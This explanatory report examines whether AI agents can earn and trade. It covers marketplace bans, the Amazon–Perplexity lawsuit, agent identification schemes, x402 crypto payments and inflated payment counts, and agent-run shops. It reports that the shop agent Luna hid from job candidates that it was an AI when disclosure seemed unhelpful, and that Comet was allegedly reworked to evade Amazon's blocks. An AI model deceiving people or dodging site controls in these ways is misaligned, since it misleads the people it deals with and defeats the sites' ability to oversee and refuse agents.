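Insurance matters more where a customer or landlord asks for proof of it. Commercial leases usually require the tenant to have liability insurance, and Amazon requires it of US marketplace sellers once their sales pass $10,000 in a month. An agent's owner can meet these requirements by buying an ordinary policy, and an AI exclusion might not matter if the other side only checks that a policy exists. A more careful customer might reject a policy with that exclusion. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* warns that the AI exclusion CG 40 47 could put a builder in breach of its contracts or make it harder for the builder to qualify for work. However, Gallagher sells insurance advice, and it doesn't name a builder that lost a job for this reason.

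An ownerless agent could not meet any of these requirements, but it would usually have failed the landlord's or marketplace's identity check first.

An owner may also have little reason to buy insurance. If Running Unattended belonged to a company with $250, a policy would mainly protect the importer, who would otherwise recover almost none of the $20,000. The importer could refuse to buy from an uninsured seller, but few people ask about insurance before spending $200 on a report.

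## Do websites and marketplaces let agents work and sell?

Most websites and marketplaces let an AI agent work or sell only through the account of a human or company, and some forbid agents even then. Sites mostly set these rules themselves, so the rules differ between sites and can change at a few weeks' notice. A site can also refuse an agent whose owner has broken no law, as several large banks did in October.

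If Tally's owner wanted more customers than Running Unattended's own site attracts, Tally could list the $39 guide on a shop marketplace, sell research as a freelancer or turn the guide into an app. Each site would have several ways to stop Tally.

### How a site keeps agents out

Some terms of service forbid automated use, whoever owns the account. Others require the account holder to be an adult human or a registered business. Tally's owner can easily meet that requirement, but is still not allowed to use a bot on a site that bans automated use.

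Platforms use identity checks to enforce the requirement for a human or business, and some of these checks are compulsory by law. Since June 2023, the US INFORM Consumers Act has required online marketplaces to verify the bank account, tax number and contact details of any seller with at least 200 sales and $5,000 in revenue over 12 months. The Act covers only new physical goods, so it would not apply to a digital guide, but a marketplace may check every seller anyway.

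The puzzles on many sign-up forms now do little to stop a capable agent. Plesner and colleagues reported in 2024 that their program solved every image puzzle it encountered in a widely used Google test. Rate limits cap how many requests an account can make, however capable the model is. They let an agent work but take away much of its speed advantage.

If a site catches a forbidden agent, it can close the account. This is a bigger risk for a business than a failed sign-up, because the account may hold unpaid earnings, customer reviews and unfinished orders.

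### What particular sites allow

Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, bans unapproved bots but has begun to let in some agents. Its *Use bots and other automation properly* covers any script, browser extension or outside service that automatically sends requests to the site or acts faster than a human could. Users who want to automate something must apply for an access key, and even with one they may not send proposals in bulk.

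Upwork has also built a server that connects its marketplace to customers' AI tools, including Claude. According to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, the trial rules that took effect on June 30 divide an agent's actions into three groups:

- The agent can search for jobs and view profiles without asking.
- It can draft proposals, messages and job posts, but the user must confirm each one, and a label must disclose that an AI wrote it.
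- It cannot sign contracts or move money. The user has to log in to Upwork and do so personally.

The user is responsible for everything the agent does. Tally could therefore find a $200 research job and write the proposal, but its owner would have to approve the proposal and accept the contract. Tally would then be closer to a delegated agent than it is at Running Unattended. These rules cover what an agent does on the site, not who writes the research afterwards.

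Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, restricts who can do the work. Its customers pay for human judgment, so its *Acceptable Use Policy* treats a task completed by a bot as "not human intelligence". Amazon may close the account of a worker who uses a bot and keep the balance. A verified owner would not help Tally, because a bot would still be doing the tasks.

eBay tightened its wording on February 20, 2026. Morton (2026), in *eBay Explicitly Bans AI "Buy For Me" Agents*, compares the old and new versions. eBay already prohibited robots and "other automated means" unless it had given express permission. The new version specifies that this includes "buy-for-me agents, LLM-driven bots" and any process that tries to place orders without human review. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI model behind most agents.)

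eBay's general ban on automated access would still apply to an agent whose owner approves each purchase, because ordering without human review is only one example of what eBay bans. The ban covers access "for any purpose", so it also affects sellers. Tally would need eBay's permission to list the guide through a browser. eBay does offer interfaces that let approved software manage a seller's listings.

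App stores, social networks and ad networks tend to focus on who is responsible for an account. Apple enrols developers either as adult individuals, whose identity it can check, or as organisations that are legal entities. X has long allowed automated accounts, but its developer policy requires a bot to disclose what it is and who is responsible for it. Google can ask advertisers for identity documents and stop the ads of those who don't supply them.

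| Where an agent might earn | Main rule | Position of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Upwork (freelance work) | Automation needs approval, and the user must sign contracts | Allowed for limited tasks under a human's account |
| Mechanical Turk (small tasks) | A human must do the work | Banned |
| eBay (shop marketplace) | No automated access without express permission | Banned unless eBay approves |
| Apple's App Store | The developer must be an adult or a legal entity | Not mentioned in the enrolment requirement, but the developer needs a legal identity |
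| X (social network) | A bot must disclose who is responsible for it | Allowed with a responsible owner |
| Stripe (payment processor) | Stripe must verify the humans behind the account | Allowed with a verified owner |
| Google Ads (advertising network) | Google can require proof of the advertiser's identity | Not mentioned in the identity requirement, but the advertiser may need verification |

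None of these sites has a known route for an ownerless agent to open an account honestly.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

It is unclear what a site that bans agents can do about one that a customer has invited. The main US case concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity with an assistant that can shop for its user.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. According to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025), Amazon's central accusation is that Perplexity committed computer fraud by not disclosing when its AI tool, Comet, was shopping for a person.

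SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Perplexity had agreed about a year earlier to stop using shopping agents on Amazon, then resumed with Comet. According to Digital Watch's *Perplexity's Comet hits Amazon's policy wall*, Perplexity maintains that an agent has the same permissions as its user.

Amazon had a useful precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a site could revoke an outside company's access even though users had shared their passwords with it, and that continuing after a written demand to stop was unauthorised access. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep Comet's assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit paused the order about a week later, according to Bloomberg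 Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

On August 4 the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order. The federal law applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court took this to mean a person, according to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026). The court considered the assistant a tool, so the assistant could not be the one accessing Amazon.

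The court held that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help. Comet runs on the user's own computer and requests pages from Amazon from there, as any browser would. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions about where to click, but the court held that Perplexity's part in this exchange did not amount to entering Amazon's computers. The California claim failed for the same reason.

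The court considered who had accessed Amazon's site, not whether Perplexity had authorisation, so its decision does not establish a general right to use agents (ZwillGen, *Web Scraping Digest*, 2026). Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) adds that the question was new and that the court answered it on the facts before it. Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

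Amazon then changed its approach, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. On September 21 it filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law than on hacking law. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. This could matter because the August ruling depended on how the software worked. If Amazon proved that Perplexity's servers had connected directly to Amazon's, the argument that only the user had accessed the site would be much weaker.

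No ruling on the amended complaint is known as of early December 2026. The August decision concerned only a temporary order, so Amazon could still win the case.

In September Amazon also blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent, after Meta declined a request to remove Amazon from it. A pop-up told Muse's users that unauthorised agents broke the conditions those users had accepted. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Muse runs on a machine in Meta's cloud, so Meta's computers, not the shopper's, presumably connect to Amazon. Muse may therefore have less protection than Comet under the August ruling, though no court is known to have decided whether connecting this way makes Meta the one accessing the site.

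### A user's permission and an agent's own trade

The Perplexity case is about whether a customer who may use a site can send an agent instead, not whether an agent can be a customer or seller on its own behalf.

If Tally's owner had a seller account and Tally operated it from the owner's computer, a court following the Ninth Circuit's ruling would probably treat Tally's visits as the owner's, which would reduce the risk of a hacking claim. But the ruling doesn't require any site to do business with an agent, and the marketplace could still close the account for breaking the terms the owner had agreed to.

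An ownerless agent has no user whose permission it could rely on. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes a passage saying that Perplexity's assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" and relies on directions from its user. An agent that decided by itself to open a shop would not fit this description. Under the court's reading of the federal law, the agent could not break it because it is not a person, but that would not give the agent an account. A marketplace would have to look for whoever released the agent.

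### Schemes for recognising an approved agent

Amazon complains that agents do not identify themselves, and several schemes now let them do so. Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard that Cloudflare has supported, lets agents sign ordinary web requests with the kind of signature used in know-your-agent schemes. The agent's operator publishes the public key on its own website, and each signature expires, which makes a copied one less useful. The site receiving the request then decides whether to admit that operator's agents and what they may do there.

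Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses similar signatures, from which a shop can also see whether the agent is there to browse or to pay. Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces the card number with a token tied to a registered agent and to the cardholder's consent. If a shopper lets an agent buy running shoes for up to $100, the shop can recognise the agent, and the bank can trace the payment to the shopper.

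These schemes suit delegated agents because there is an operator to approve and a customer to charge. An ownerless agent would have trouble getting approved, because approval normally depends on a company that accepts the scheme's rules and handles complaints. It also could not honestly get a card token, because a bank issues the card to a customer it has identified.

A site could admit any agent with a consistent signature and a good record. That might be enough for reading public pages, but a marketplace that pays sellers would still need to know who it was paying.

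Identification also makes an agent easier to block. Amazon wants agents to respect a site's decision about whether to take part, so a site could still refuse Muse even if it signed its requests. An agent's operator has little reason to sign requests to a site that is likely to refuse them, unless the site requires it. Salesforce, which sells business software, does require agents that use its programming interfaces to have clear and distinct identities (Salesforce, 2026).

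An access key linked to the seller's account lets the marketplace see which business the agent works for and restrict the key without closing the account.

### Are the bans about safety or competition?

Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency as its reasons for blocking Muse. Amazon believes that Muse captures and stores customers' login details. Meta says the details go into secure storage and that Muse cannot see them. Amazon's spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should operate openly and let restaurants opt out.

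Spam is a better reason for restricting agents that sell. A freelancer might write five careful proposals in a day, while an agent could send 500. If many freelancers used agents, clients could not read all the proposals and might leave the site. Marketplaces also need someone to pursue when a seller takes the money and delivers nothing.

Advertising gives Amazon another motive. Amazon made $68 billion from advertising last year, about 10% of its revenue, according to TechSpot. Much of that depends on shoppers seeing sponsored products, which an agent can ignore. Scot Wingo, whose company helps retailers prepare for shopping agents, told Modern Retail (2025) that Amazon wants to be "the front door" and not just "the back end of the internet".

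Critics therefore see the bans as a way for large companies to protect their own services. Amazon has its own shopping assistants. Its "Buy For Me" feature displays products from other companies' websites, and Morton notes that small businesses complained it used their product data without consent. That is hard to reconcile with Amazon's view that businesses should decide whether to take part. eBay's ban presumably exempts OpenAI, which has been testing an agent with eBay, according to EMARKETER's *Ebay joins Amazon in tightening control over AI shopping agents*. The Ninth Circuit was also concerned about competition, and said the order against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

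This criticism is most convincing for shopping agents, which compete with a site's own assistant and reduce the value of its advertisements. It is weaker for agents that sell, because a marketplace that takes a commission gains from every honest sale, whoever wrote the listing. It therefore has a reason to admit agents once it can control spam and hold an owner responsible. Upwork's trial is a cautious step toward admitting them. On Mechanical Turk, a ban protects customers who are paying specifically for human work.

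### How well do the bans work?

No major marketplace is known to publish the share of agents it catches, so the evidence is indirect. Many sites first use robots.txt, a file listing the pages automated visitors should avoid. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* notes that the instructions to OpenAI's bots in Amazon's robots.txt are not legally binding and that the bots can ignore them.

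Technical blocks are stronger, but operators can respond to them. According to Retail Insight Network, Amazon alleges that Perplexity released new versions of Comet to avoid detection, and says it spent heavily on tracking and blocking them. Amazon recognised Muse, although it says Muse does not identify itself. Software that visits from a company's cloud may be easier to spot than an agent in a customer's own browser.

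Bans on automated work are harder to enforce when the site sees only the finished answer. In a small 2023 experiment on Mechanical Turk, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of workers had used a language model to summarise medical abstracts. Those workers were people using AI, not independent agents, but the result suggests that Amazon could not reliably tell whether a person or a model had written the text.

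Enforcement also affects people who are not running agents. Upwork warns that job-alert tools and extensions that refresh a page can lead to a restriction or block. It makes no exceptions because its systems detect the behaviour automatically. An agent working at human speed could keep its account when a person using such an extension loses theirs.

A ban can work without detection if the agent chooses to respect it, as GPT-6.2 Astra did when it refused to accept websites' terms. Weak detection may let an agent that ignores the rules make a few sales but not earn a dependable income, because the marketplace can still discover the agent months later, when its account has more money and reviews to lose.

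## Do crypto wallets get around the barriers?

A crypto wallet lets an AI agent receive and spend money without a bank account or an identity check. A legal person is still needed to rent a server from an ordinary provider, pay tax or turn the agent's tokens into dollars in an account. Whoever runs the agent's server can also usually copy its key and take the money, and the company that issued the tokens can often freeze them.

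### Armstrong's argument

Brian Armstrong, who runs the crypto exchange Coinbase, made the best-known case for wallets. On March 9, 2026, he predicted on X that more AI agents than humans would very soon be making transactions. Asianet Newsable's *AI agents may soon outnumber humans in payments* quotes his reason: "They can't open a bank account, but they can own a crypto wallet." FinTech Weekly (2026) explains that an agent cannot satisfy know-your-customer rules, but a wallet needs only a private key, which can be generated without an identity check.

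A private key is essentially a very large random number. A program can generate one and calculate the matching public address in a fraction of a second, without anyone's approval. A version of Tally with no owner could generate a key, put the address on its website, and receive $39 in stablecoins from a customer on another continent within hours. The restrictions that large banks imposed on agents in October would not affect the sale.

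Wallets also suit very small sales. Xu points out that card processors charge a minimum fee of around 30 cents plus a percentage, so a sale for a few cents loses money. Transfers on some blockchains cost less than a cent, so an agent could sell single answers at 5 cents each.

Coinbase gains if Armstrong is right, because it built Base, a blockchain for such payments, and the main protocol for making them. He is still correct about keys, but his use of the word "own" is questionable, because controlling a wallet does not make an agent the legal owner of the tokens in it.

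### One payment from request to settlement

The x402 protocol lets software pay for a web request with a stablecoin transfer. It is named after "402 Payment Required", a status code that the web's designers defined in the 1990s and reserved for future use. Coinbase revived the code in May 2025, according to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026).

Suppose Tally sells import-duty lookups for 5 cents each, and a furniture importer's agent wants the rate for a chair. The steps below follow *Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies* (2025) and *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* by Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026).

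1. The importer's agent sends an ordinary web request to Tally's server.
2. The server replies with the code 402 and its terms, which are the price, the address of Tally's wallet and the token it accepts. This is usually USDC, a dollar stablecoin from the company Circle.
3. The importer's agent signs an authorisation to move 5 cents to that address. It then repeats the request with the signature attached. No money has moved yet.
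4. Tally's server, or an outside service called a facilitator, checks the signature. The facilitator sends the authorisation to the blockchain and pays the network fee.
5. The smart contract behind USDC moves 5 cents from the importer's address to Tally's.
6. The server sends the duty rate and a record of the payment.

The whole exchange takes about a second. Neither side opens an account, and no human approves anything. The facilitator can only pass on the transfer the buyer signed, so it cannot send the 5 cents elsewhere. It could refuse to handle Tally's payments, but anyone can run a facilitator, so Tally could switch to another or set up its own.

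The seller receives the full 5 cents because x402 has no fee of its own, and facilitators currently pay the network fees. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) estimates that in August the fees on Base equalled about a fifth of a typical agent payment. If facilitators stopped paying them, sellers of very cheap lookups would notice the added cost.

### Following the money out of the wallet

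If the ownerless Tally sold 20,000 lookups and held $1,000 in USDC, how freely it could spend the money would depend on what it was buying.

Other x402 services are easy for an agent to buy. According to FintecDaily's summary of an October report by the analysis firm Chainalysis, the largest category of purchases was model inference, meaning paid use of an AI model, followed by data and search services. One answer from a model might cost 2 cents and a piece of code 8 cents. An agent could therefore earn stablecoins and spend them on the model it runs on, which is the best evidence that an ownerless agent could cover some of its own costs. However, a seller that resells another company's model presumably has an ordinary account with the developer, with a legal person behind it.

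Hosting is harder because most large providers want a customer who can accept their terms. Cloudflare lets an agent buy a domain and publish a site, but only on behalf of a human user. In June, Amazon's cloud business added x402 to CloudFront, which delivers websites, and to WAF, which filters their visitors, according to BanklessTimes' *Coinbase and AWS Integrate x402 to Let AI Agents Pay With Crypto* (2026). That should help websites charge visiting agents, but it doesn't let an agent with a wallet and no owner rent a server from Amazon.

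Xu instead proposes a market where people list spare processors on a blockchain, agents bid for them, and smart contracts handle the payment. Agents would pay for computing and energy out of their earnings. Xu does not report a test of an agent supporting itself this way.

A human supplier might accept tokens more readily. If Tally offered a freelance illustrator $200 in USDC for a new cover, the illustrator could take it, but could not transfer the copyright to Tally, which cannot own it. If Tally asked for a second version and didn't pay for it, the illustrator would have no customer to sue. A larger supplier would probably want a company name for its contract and invoice.

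PYMNTS's *Coinbase Enables Businesses to Get Paid by AI Agents* (2026) reports that customers of Coinbase's business service have been able to take payments from AI agents since August. The agent can be the buyer in these sales, but the customer receiving the money is a business.

Paying tax still requires a legal person, and profit is taxable even when it is paid in tokens. If Tally has an owner, the owner reports the income. If it has no owner, Tally could set aside part of its $1,000 for tax but would have no proper way to pay, because it cannot get a taxpayer number without naming a human. If the tax authority later found someone it regarded as the owner, that person could get a tax bill for income they never knew about.

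To turn the $1,000 into a bank balance, Tally would need an off-ramp, a service that converts crypto into ordinary money. This could be an exchange or, for some customers, the stablecoin's issuer. These services check their customers' identities, and so does the bank that receives the money. Tally could offer a stranger a share for cashing the tokens, but the dollars would then be in the stranger's account, and Tally could not sue if the stranger kept them all.

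Money can move from wallet to wallet as long as the people or programs receiving it are willing to hold tokens. An agent that sells data and buys only data and inference may rarely need to use ordinary money. One that sells a $39 guide to the public, advertises it and gives refunds would need to do so almost every day.

### Who else can reach the money?

Even if an agent's wallet is self-custodied, whoever administers the computer it runs on can usually reach the money. The program has to keep its key where it can use it, usually in a file or in the computer's memory, and the administrator can normally read both. If Tally runs on its owner's laptop, the owner can copy the key and empty the wallet. If it runs on a rented server, anyone with the password to the hosting account can probably do the same.

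Many agents don't have even this much control. Ling and colleagues describe platforms that hold the keys for their users' agents and top up the agents' wallets from a single pool. The agent may be able to request payments freely, but a court can order the company that runs the platform to hand over the money, just as it could order a bank.

A stablecoin's issuer can also intervene without the key. The coin's smart contract records balances, and the issuer may have built in a way to stop an address from sending tokens. Moving the agent to another server would not help, because the restriction applies to the address. A small seller of duty rates is unlikely to be blocked this way unless it becomes the subject of a court order or a police investigation.

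Nearly all x402 payments still rely on USDC, a token from a single company, even though they are supposed to work without banks. TRM Labs, a blockchain analysis company, traced $52.68 million in x402 payments, and Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, found that $52.47 million of it, or 99.6%, was in USDC. An agent could convert its earnings into a cryptocurrency that has no issuer, but its savings would then rise and fall with the market, and it would have to convert them back to pay most x402 sellers.

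A legal owner can also control the tokens. The creator of the chatbot Truth Terminal plans for an organisation to hold the chatbot's assets. The humans running that organisation would decide what to do with the assets, within its rules.

### Can hardware keep the key from the developer?

A developer might want to prove that they cannot take the agent's money, because customers and lenders would then trust the agent more, and people who want it to be independent might too. Xu's proposal uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor designed to hide its contents even from the machine's administrator.

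The agent would generate its key inside this protected area and never send it out. The processor can then issue an attestation, a signed proof that the hardware is genuine, that the running code matches a published hash, and that the key has not been exposed. The hash is a short string calculated from the whole program, so if the developer added one line to send the $1,000 to their own wallet, the hash would change and the new program would fail the check.

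This would be an improvement over keeping the key in an ordinary file, but it would still depend on people. An attestation shows which program is running, not whether the program is fair. It would be valid even if the original code let the developer withdraw everything, so somebody has to read and understand the code.

If nobody can change the program, nobody can fix a bug or replace an outdated model, but a developer who can change it could write an update that releases the key. A committee or a vote of token holders could be required to approve updates, but the committee members or token holders could agree to divide the money among themselves.

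Somebody also has to supply the machine and its electricity, and whoever does can switch it off. That would not let them spend the $1,000, but it would stop Tally from spending it. If that machine held the only copy of the key, nobody could ever spend the money.

The model may be outside the protected area. If Tally sends its questions to a commercial model over the internet, the program guarding the key acts on whatever answers come back. The company running the model could close the account, and someone who could alter the answers could direct Tally's payments without seeing the key. Running a smaller open model inside the protected hardware would avoid both risks, but that model would probably be less capable. The setup also relies on the chip's manufacturer, because a flaw in the chip could expose the key.

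If the hardware worked as intended, the importer who lost $20,000 on a wrong duty rate might win in court and find that no human could open Tally's wallet. The issuer could freeze the tokens to stop Tally from spending them, but whether the importer got paid would depend on the issuer's technology and the court's order.

### The US proposals on identifying stablecoin users

The GENIUS Act, a US law on payment stablecoins, takes effect on January 18, 2027. It requires issuers to identify their account holders, but there is a dispute over who counts as an account holder.

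Five federal agencies published a proposed rule, *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026), in the Federal Register on June 22, 2026. It would require an issuer to identify people who deal with it directly. Owning or controlling the issuer's tokens, or sending them through a smart contract, would not by itself create an account. If the importer's agent paid Tally 5 cents, Circle would not have to identify either of them. But if Tally sent its $1,000 to Circle and asked for dollars, that could create an account, and Circle would have to find out who the customer was.

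Applicants must provide much the same information as at a bank, and companies must also give their date of formation. A virtual office address would not be enough. Tally would again need a human to apply.

The agencies considered the alternative of treating anyone who received a token as the issuer's customer. They thought this could "potentially cripple the industry" and would be nearly impossible to carry out, because a smart contract does not collect names and an issuer has no way to interview everyone who might receive its tokens.

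Most people buy and sell stablecoins through exchanges and other firms that operate between the issuer and the public. *Stablecoin KYC Debate Moves to Exchanges and Wallets* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that regulators want the identification rules to explicitly cover such firms if they have customer relationships. On August 17 the Treasury separately proposed extending liability under the GENIUS Act to exchanges, according to *Treasury stablecoin proposal casts broad compliance net* (Sanneh, 2026). US exchanges may already have to verify identities for some transactions under the rules for money transmitters, so this would tighten existing checks more than add new ones.

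The proposal on freezing would go further by requiring issuers to have the technology to block, freeze and reject transactions, including transfers between third parties (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026). Some issuers already have this technology. Issuers could choose the method, but other laws and court orders would determine when to use it. An ownerless agent could therefore stay anonymous to the issuer, but the issuer could still stop the agent's payments.

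None of these identification or freezing rules is known to be final as of early December. Comments on the identification proposal closed on August 21. Troutman (2026), a law firm, expects a final version in 2027, with compliance required 12 months later, in 2028. The rule would cover about 50 issuers at first. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency finished its main stablecoin rule in October, but Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026) notes that this rule leaves money laundering and sanctions to a later one.

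In early November, FinCEN withdrew a six-year-old proposal to collect identifying information on many more cross-border transfers, including those in cryptocurrency, as Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reports. For now, US policy is moving towards stricter checks on exchanging tokens for dollars and lighter checks, or none, on moving tokens between private wallets.

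### Five counts of the same payments

Armstrong's prediction is about numbers, but it is hard to tell how much agents use their wallets. Although blockchains are public, published totals for x402 range from $15 million over about a year to $2.6 billion in one month.

TRM Labs counted 198.9 million payments, worth $52.7 million in total, that passed through known facilitators on the Base, Solana and Polygon blockchains between May 2025 and its report of September 9, 2026. The average payment was 26 cents. Ling and colleagues used a similar method for a shorter period and got almost the same total value. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives a much lower "adjusted" figure that seems to date from spring 2026.

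| Count | Period | What it includes | Payments | Value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hodge (TRM Labs) | May 2025 to about September 2026 | Known facilitators on Base, Solana and Polygon | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | 26 cents |
| Ling and colleagues | September 17, 2025 to June 23, 2026 | Known facilitators on Base and Solana | 186.2 million | $53.2 million | 29 cents |
| Chainalysis, as reported by FintecDaily | Up to September 2026 | x402 on Base, Solana and other blockchains | Over 165 million | Over $50 million | About 30 cents |
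| Visa | From May 2025, apparently to spring 2026 | x402 volume after adjustment | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | 14 cents |
| Bitquery | August 2026 only | Every signed USDC authorisation on five blockchains | 18.3 million | $2.59 billion | $142 |

Bitquery's total is so large because it includes payments unrelated to x402. x402's web messages are exchanged off the blockchain, and *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that the resulting transfer is indistinguishable from any other signed USDC authorisation. Shops, trading sites and services that move money between blockchains use the same kind of transfer. One such service accounted for 88% of the value in August. Bitquery acknowledges this and concludes that almost none of the money came from AI agents.

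Ling and colleagues tested how much this matters on Base. Counting every signed authorisation gave 140.3 million payments worth $772 million. Counting only those that passed through a known facilitator gave 136.7 million worth $44 million. The filter removed under 3% of the payments but 94% of the money, because the transfers that did not belong were few and large.

Most payments are also smaller than the averages. In the Chainalysis data for Base, 87% of payments were between a hundredth of a cent and 10 cents.

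### Wallets that pay themselves

A payment through a facilitator may not be a sale. The facilitator covers the network fee, so someone who controls two wallets can send a cent back and forth all day at almost no cost. Ling and colleagues estimate that a person could reproduce all 136.7 million payments on Base for about $356,000 in fees, which the facilitators would pay. People running a project have a reason to do this if they want it to look popular or hope for a reward linked to activity.

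Artemis, a crypto data company, marks such payments as "gamed". Four Pillars, a crypto research firm, reports that they made up an average of 63.94% of transactions between November 9, 2025 and February 7, 2026, and 90% on the worst day. Outsiders cannot check these figures, because Artemis does not publish its full rules in case people use them to evade detection.

Ling and colleagues, who do explain their method, traced who had funded each wallet on Base and where the money went afterwards, then grouped linked wallets. They classed 21% of payments as fictitious because the money went back to the same wallet or never left a closed group. Another 64% stayed within a linked group that was not completely closed. Artemis's figure is also 64%, but it measures something different over a different period. Only 15% of payments reached someone outside any group they could identify.

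Some of the payments are hard to explain honestly. Three wallets made about 27 million payments to themselves in November 2025, a fifth of all x402 payments on Base in the study, and all three stopped within two seconds of each other. In another group, a funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each. Those wallets made 31.6 million payments to one address, which returned 98% of the money to the funder. Ling and colleagues do not call the second pattern fake, because a company that holds wallets for many real users could record its internal transfers in a similar way.

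Filters can also count artificial transactions as real. In late January 2026, the number of Polygon transactions that Artemis classified as "real" rose sharply. Four Pillars examined about 2.1 million Polygon payments from that period and found that 30 new wallets had made 91.8% of them. Nearly every payment was for exactly one cent and went to the same address, which belongs to a service that charges agents for data it collects from X. Four Pillars thought the surge could be a large test by real agents or an attempt to inflate the numbers, and reported that it faded in early February. But Bitquery lists the same address as the recipient of 5.7 million one-cent payments in August, worth about $57,000 in all.

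### How much of it comes from agents?

TRM Labs removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million, about half of its total. It then tried to separate agents from ordinary scripts, which make identical payments.

Its looser test counted a payer as an agent if the payments averaged under a dollar and varied in size, on the theory that an agent tries different services while a script buys the same thing repeatedly. The stricter test also required activity over several months, and either an entry in a public register of agents or payments to more than one seller. By these tests, agents accounted for between 0.6% and 7.5% of the $25.6 million, or roughly $154,000 to $1.9 million over some 16 months. Hodge also estimates that agents moved about $5,000 to $11,000 a month in 2026, which fits the lower end of that range.

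These estimates are based on behaviour, so they don't confirm which buyers are agents. Hodge acknowledges that the tests may miss agents that do one job and pay one price for it. They could also count a script that buys from two sellers at different prices. Ling and colleagues also give a range, but for how much of the trade on Base may have been independent. The low end, $188,000, is the amount that demonstrably reached an advertised service from outside its group. The high end, $20.3 million, is the amount they could not show to be fictitious. Some of that trade could have come from people running scripts.

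A public ledger doesn't always show whether an AI agent controls a wallet. Over 52 days from mid-July, one wallet on Base made 13.2 million payments of around 0.7 cents each, about three per second, day and night. All of them went to one address, which had sent money out only six times. The wallet could belong to an agent buying large amounts of data or to a company moving money between its own wallets. Bitquery could not tell whether an AI was involved, and the record doesn't name an owner.

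No published count separates ownerless agents from delegated or human-backed ones, and an agent with an owner can leave the same records as an agent without one. People can declare in the public registers that they own an agent's address, but this is voluntary, nobody verifies it, and most participants do not do it.

### What sellers earn

Most sellers on x402 earn very little, which matters more to an agent seeking an income than x402's total volume. Bitquery found 54,383 addresses that received a payment on Base in August. The median address received $2.50 that month, and two in five received less than a dollar. At the median rate, Tally would need six months to earn enough to pay a $15 domain bill.

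Listing a service does not bring in many customers either. In June, Ling and colleagues found 25,163 listings for Base in Coinbase's catalogue of x402 services, which led to only 811 different payment addresses. Of those, 624 had ever received a payment and 249 had earned at least $10 in total. When the researchers contacted the 910 websites behind the listings, only about half still returned a working payment request.

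Without an identity check, sellers can evidently start and stop easily. Of the 80,642 addresses that sold something on Base in July, fewer than 6% sold anything in August. But of the 95 that received at least 1,000 payments in July, 97% were still selling a month later. Some of these may be real businesses with steady customers, but given the 337 linked wallets, it would be unwise to assume so without checking who was paying them.

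## What happens when humans supply the accounts and leave the agent to run the business?

AI agents have mostly lost money even when humans gave them a bank account, a payment card and, in two cases, a shop. Most of the published experiments come from two start-ups, Andon Labs and Bottleneck Labs. Human backing removed most of the legal and banking barriers, which made other causes of failure easier to see.

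An agent may fail because it cannot use a service it needs (access), people see its offer and do not want it (demand), it makes a poor decision (judgement), or it deceives and annoys people (conduct). Only an access failure can result from a barrier other than the agent's lack of skill, and only if a much better agent would have been blocked too.

### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

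Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and left the rest to an agent called Luna, blooloop's *Andon Market* reports. Luna had $100,000 and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. It advertised jobs, interviewed candidates by phone and hired two people. Andon Labs legally employs them and guarantees their pay, so their wages do not depend on how well Luna runs the shop (Fortune, 2026).

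Luna made mistakes with the work schedule and placed large orders that the shop did not need. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF* adds that Luna did not tell job candidates it was an AI when it judged that disclosure would hurt its chances of hiring them. There is less evidence about permits. *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*, a brief summary, says Luna arranged internet service, security and rubbish collection, but mentions trouble with some legal permits.

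The Stockholm café, which opened in mid-April 2026, is better documented. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Andon Labs again signed the lease and employs the staff. The company sent the lease to Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini. Mona turned it into a list of tasks, including a food business registration and a $13,000 deposit. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* says the agent then arranged electricity and internet contracts and obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating. Euronews (2026) cites Andon Labs for a similar list, so most of this is the company's own account.

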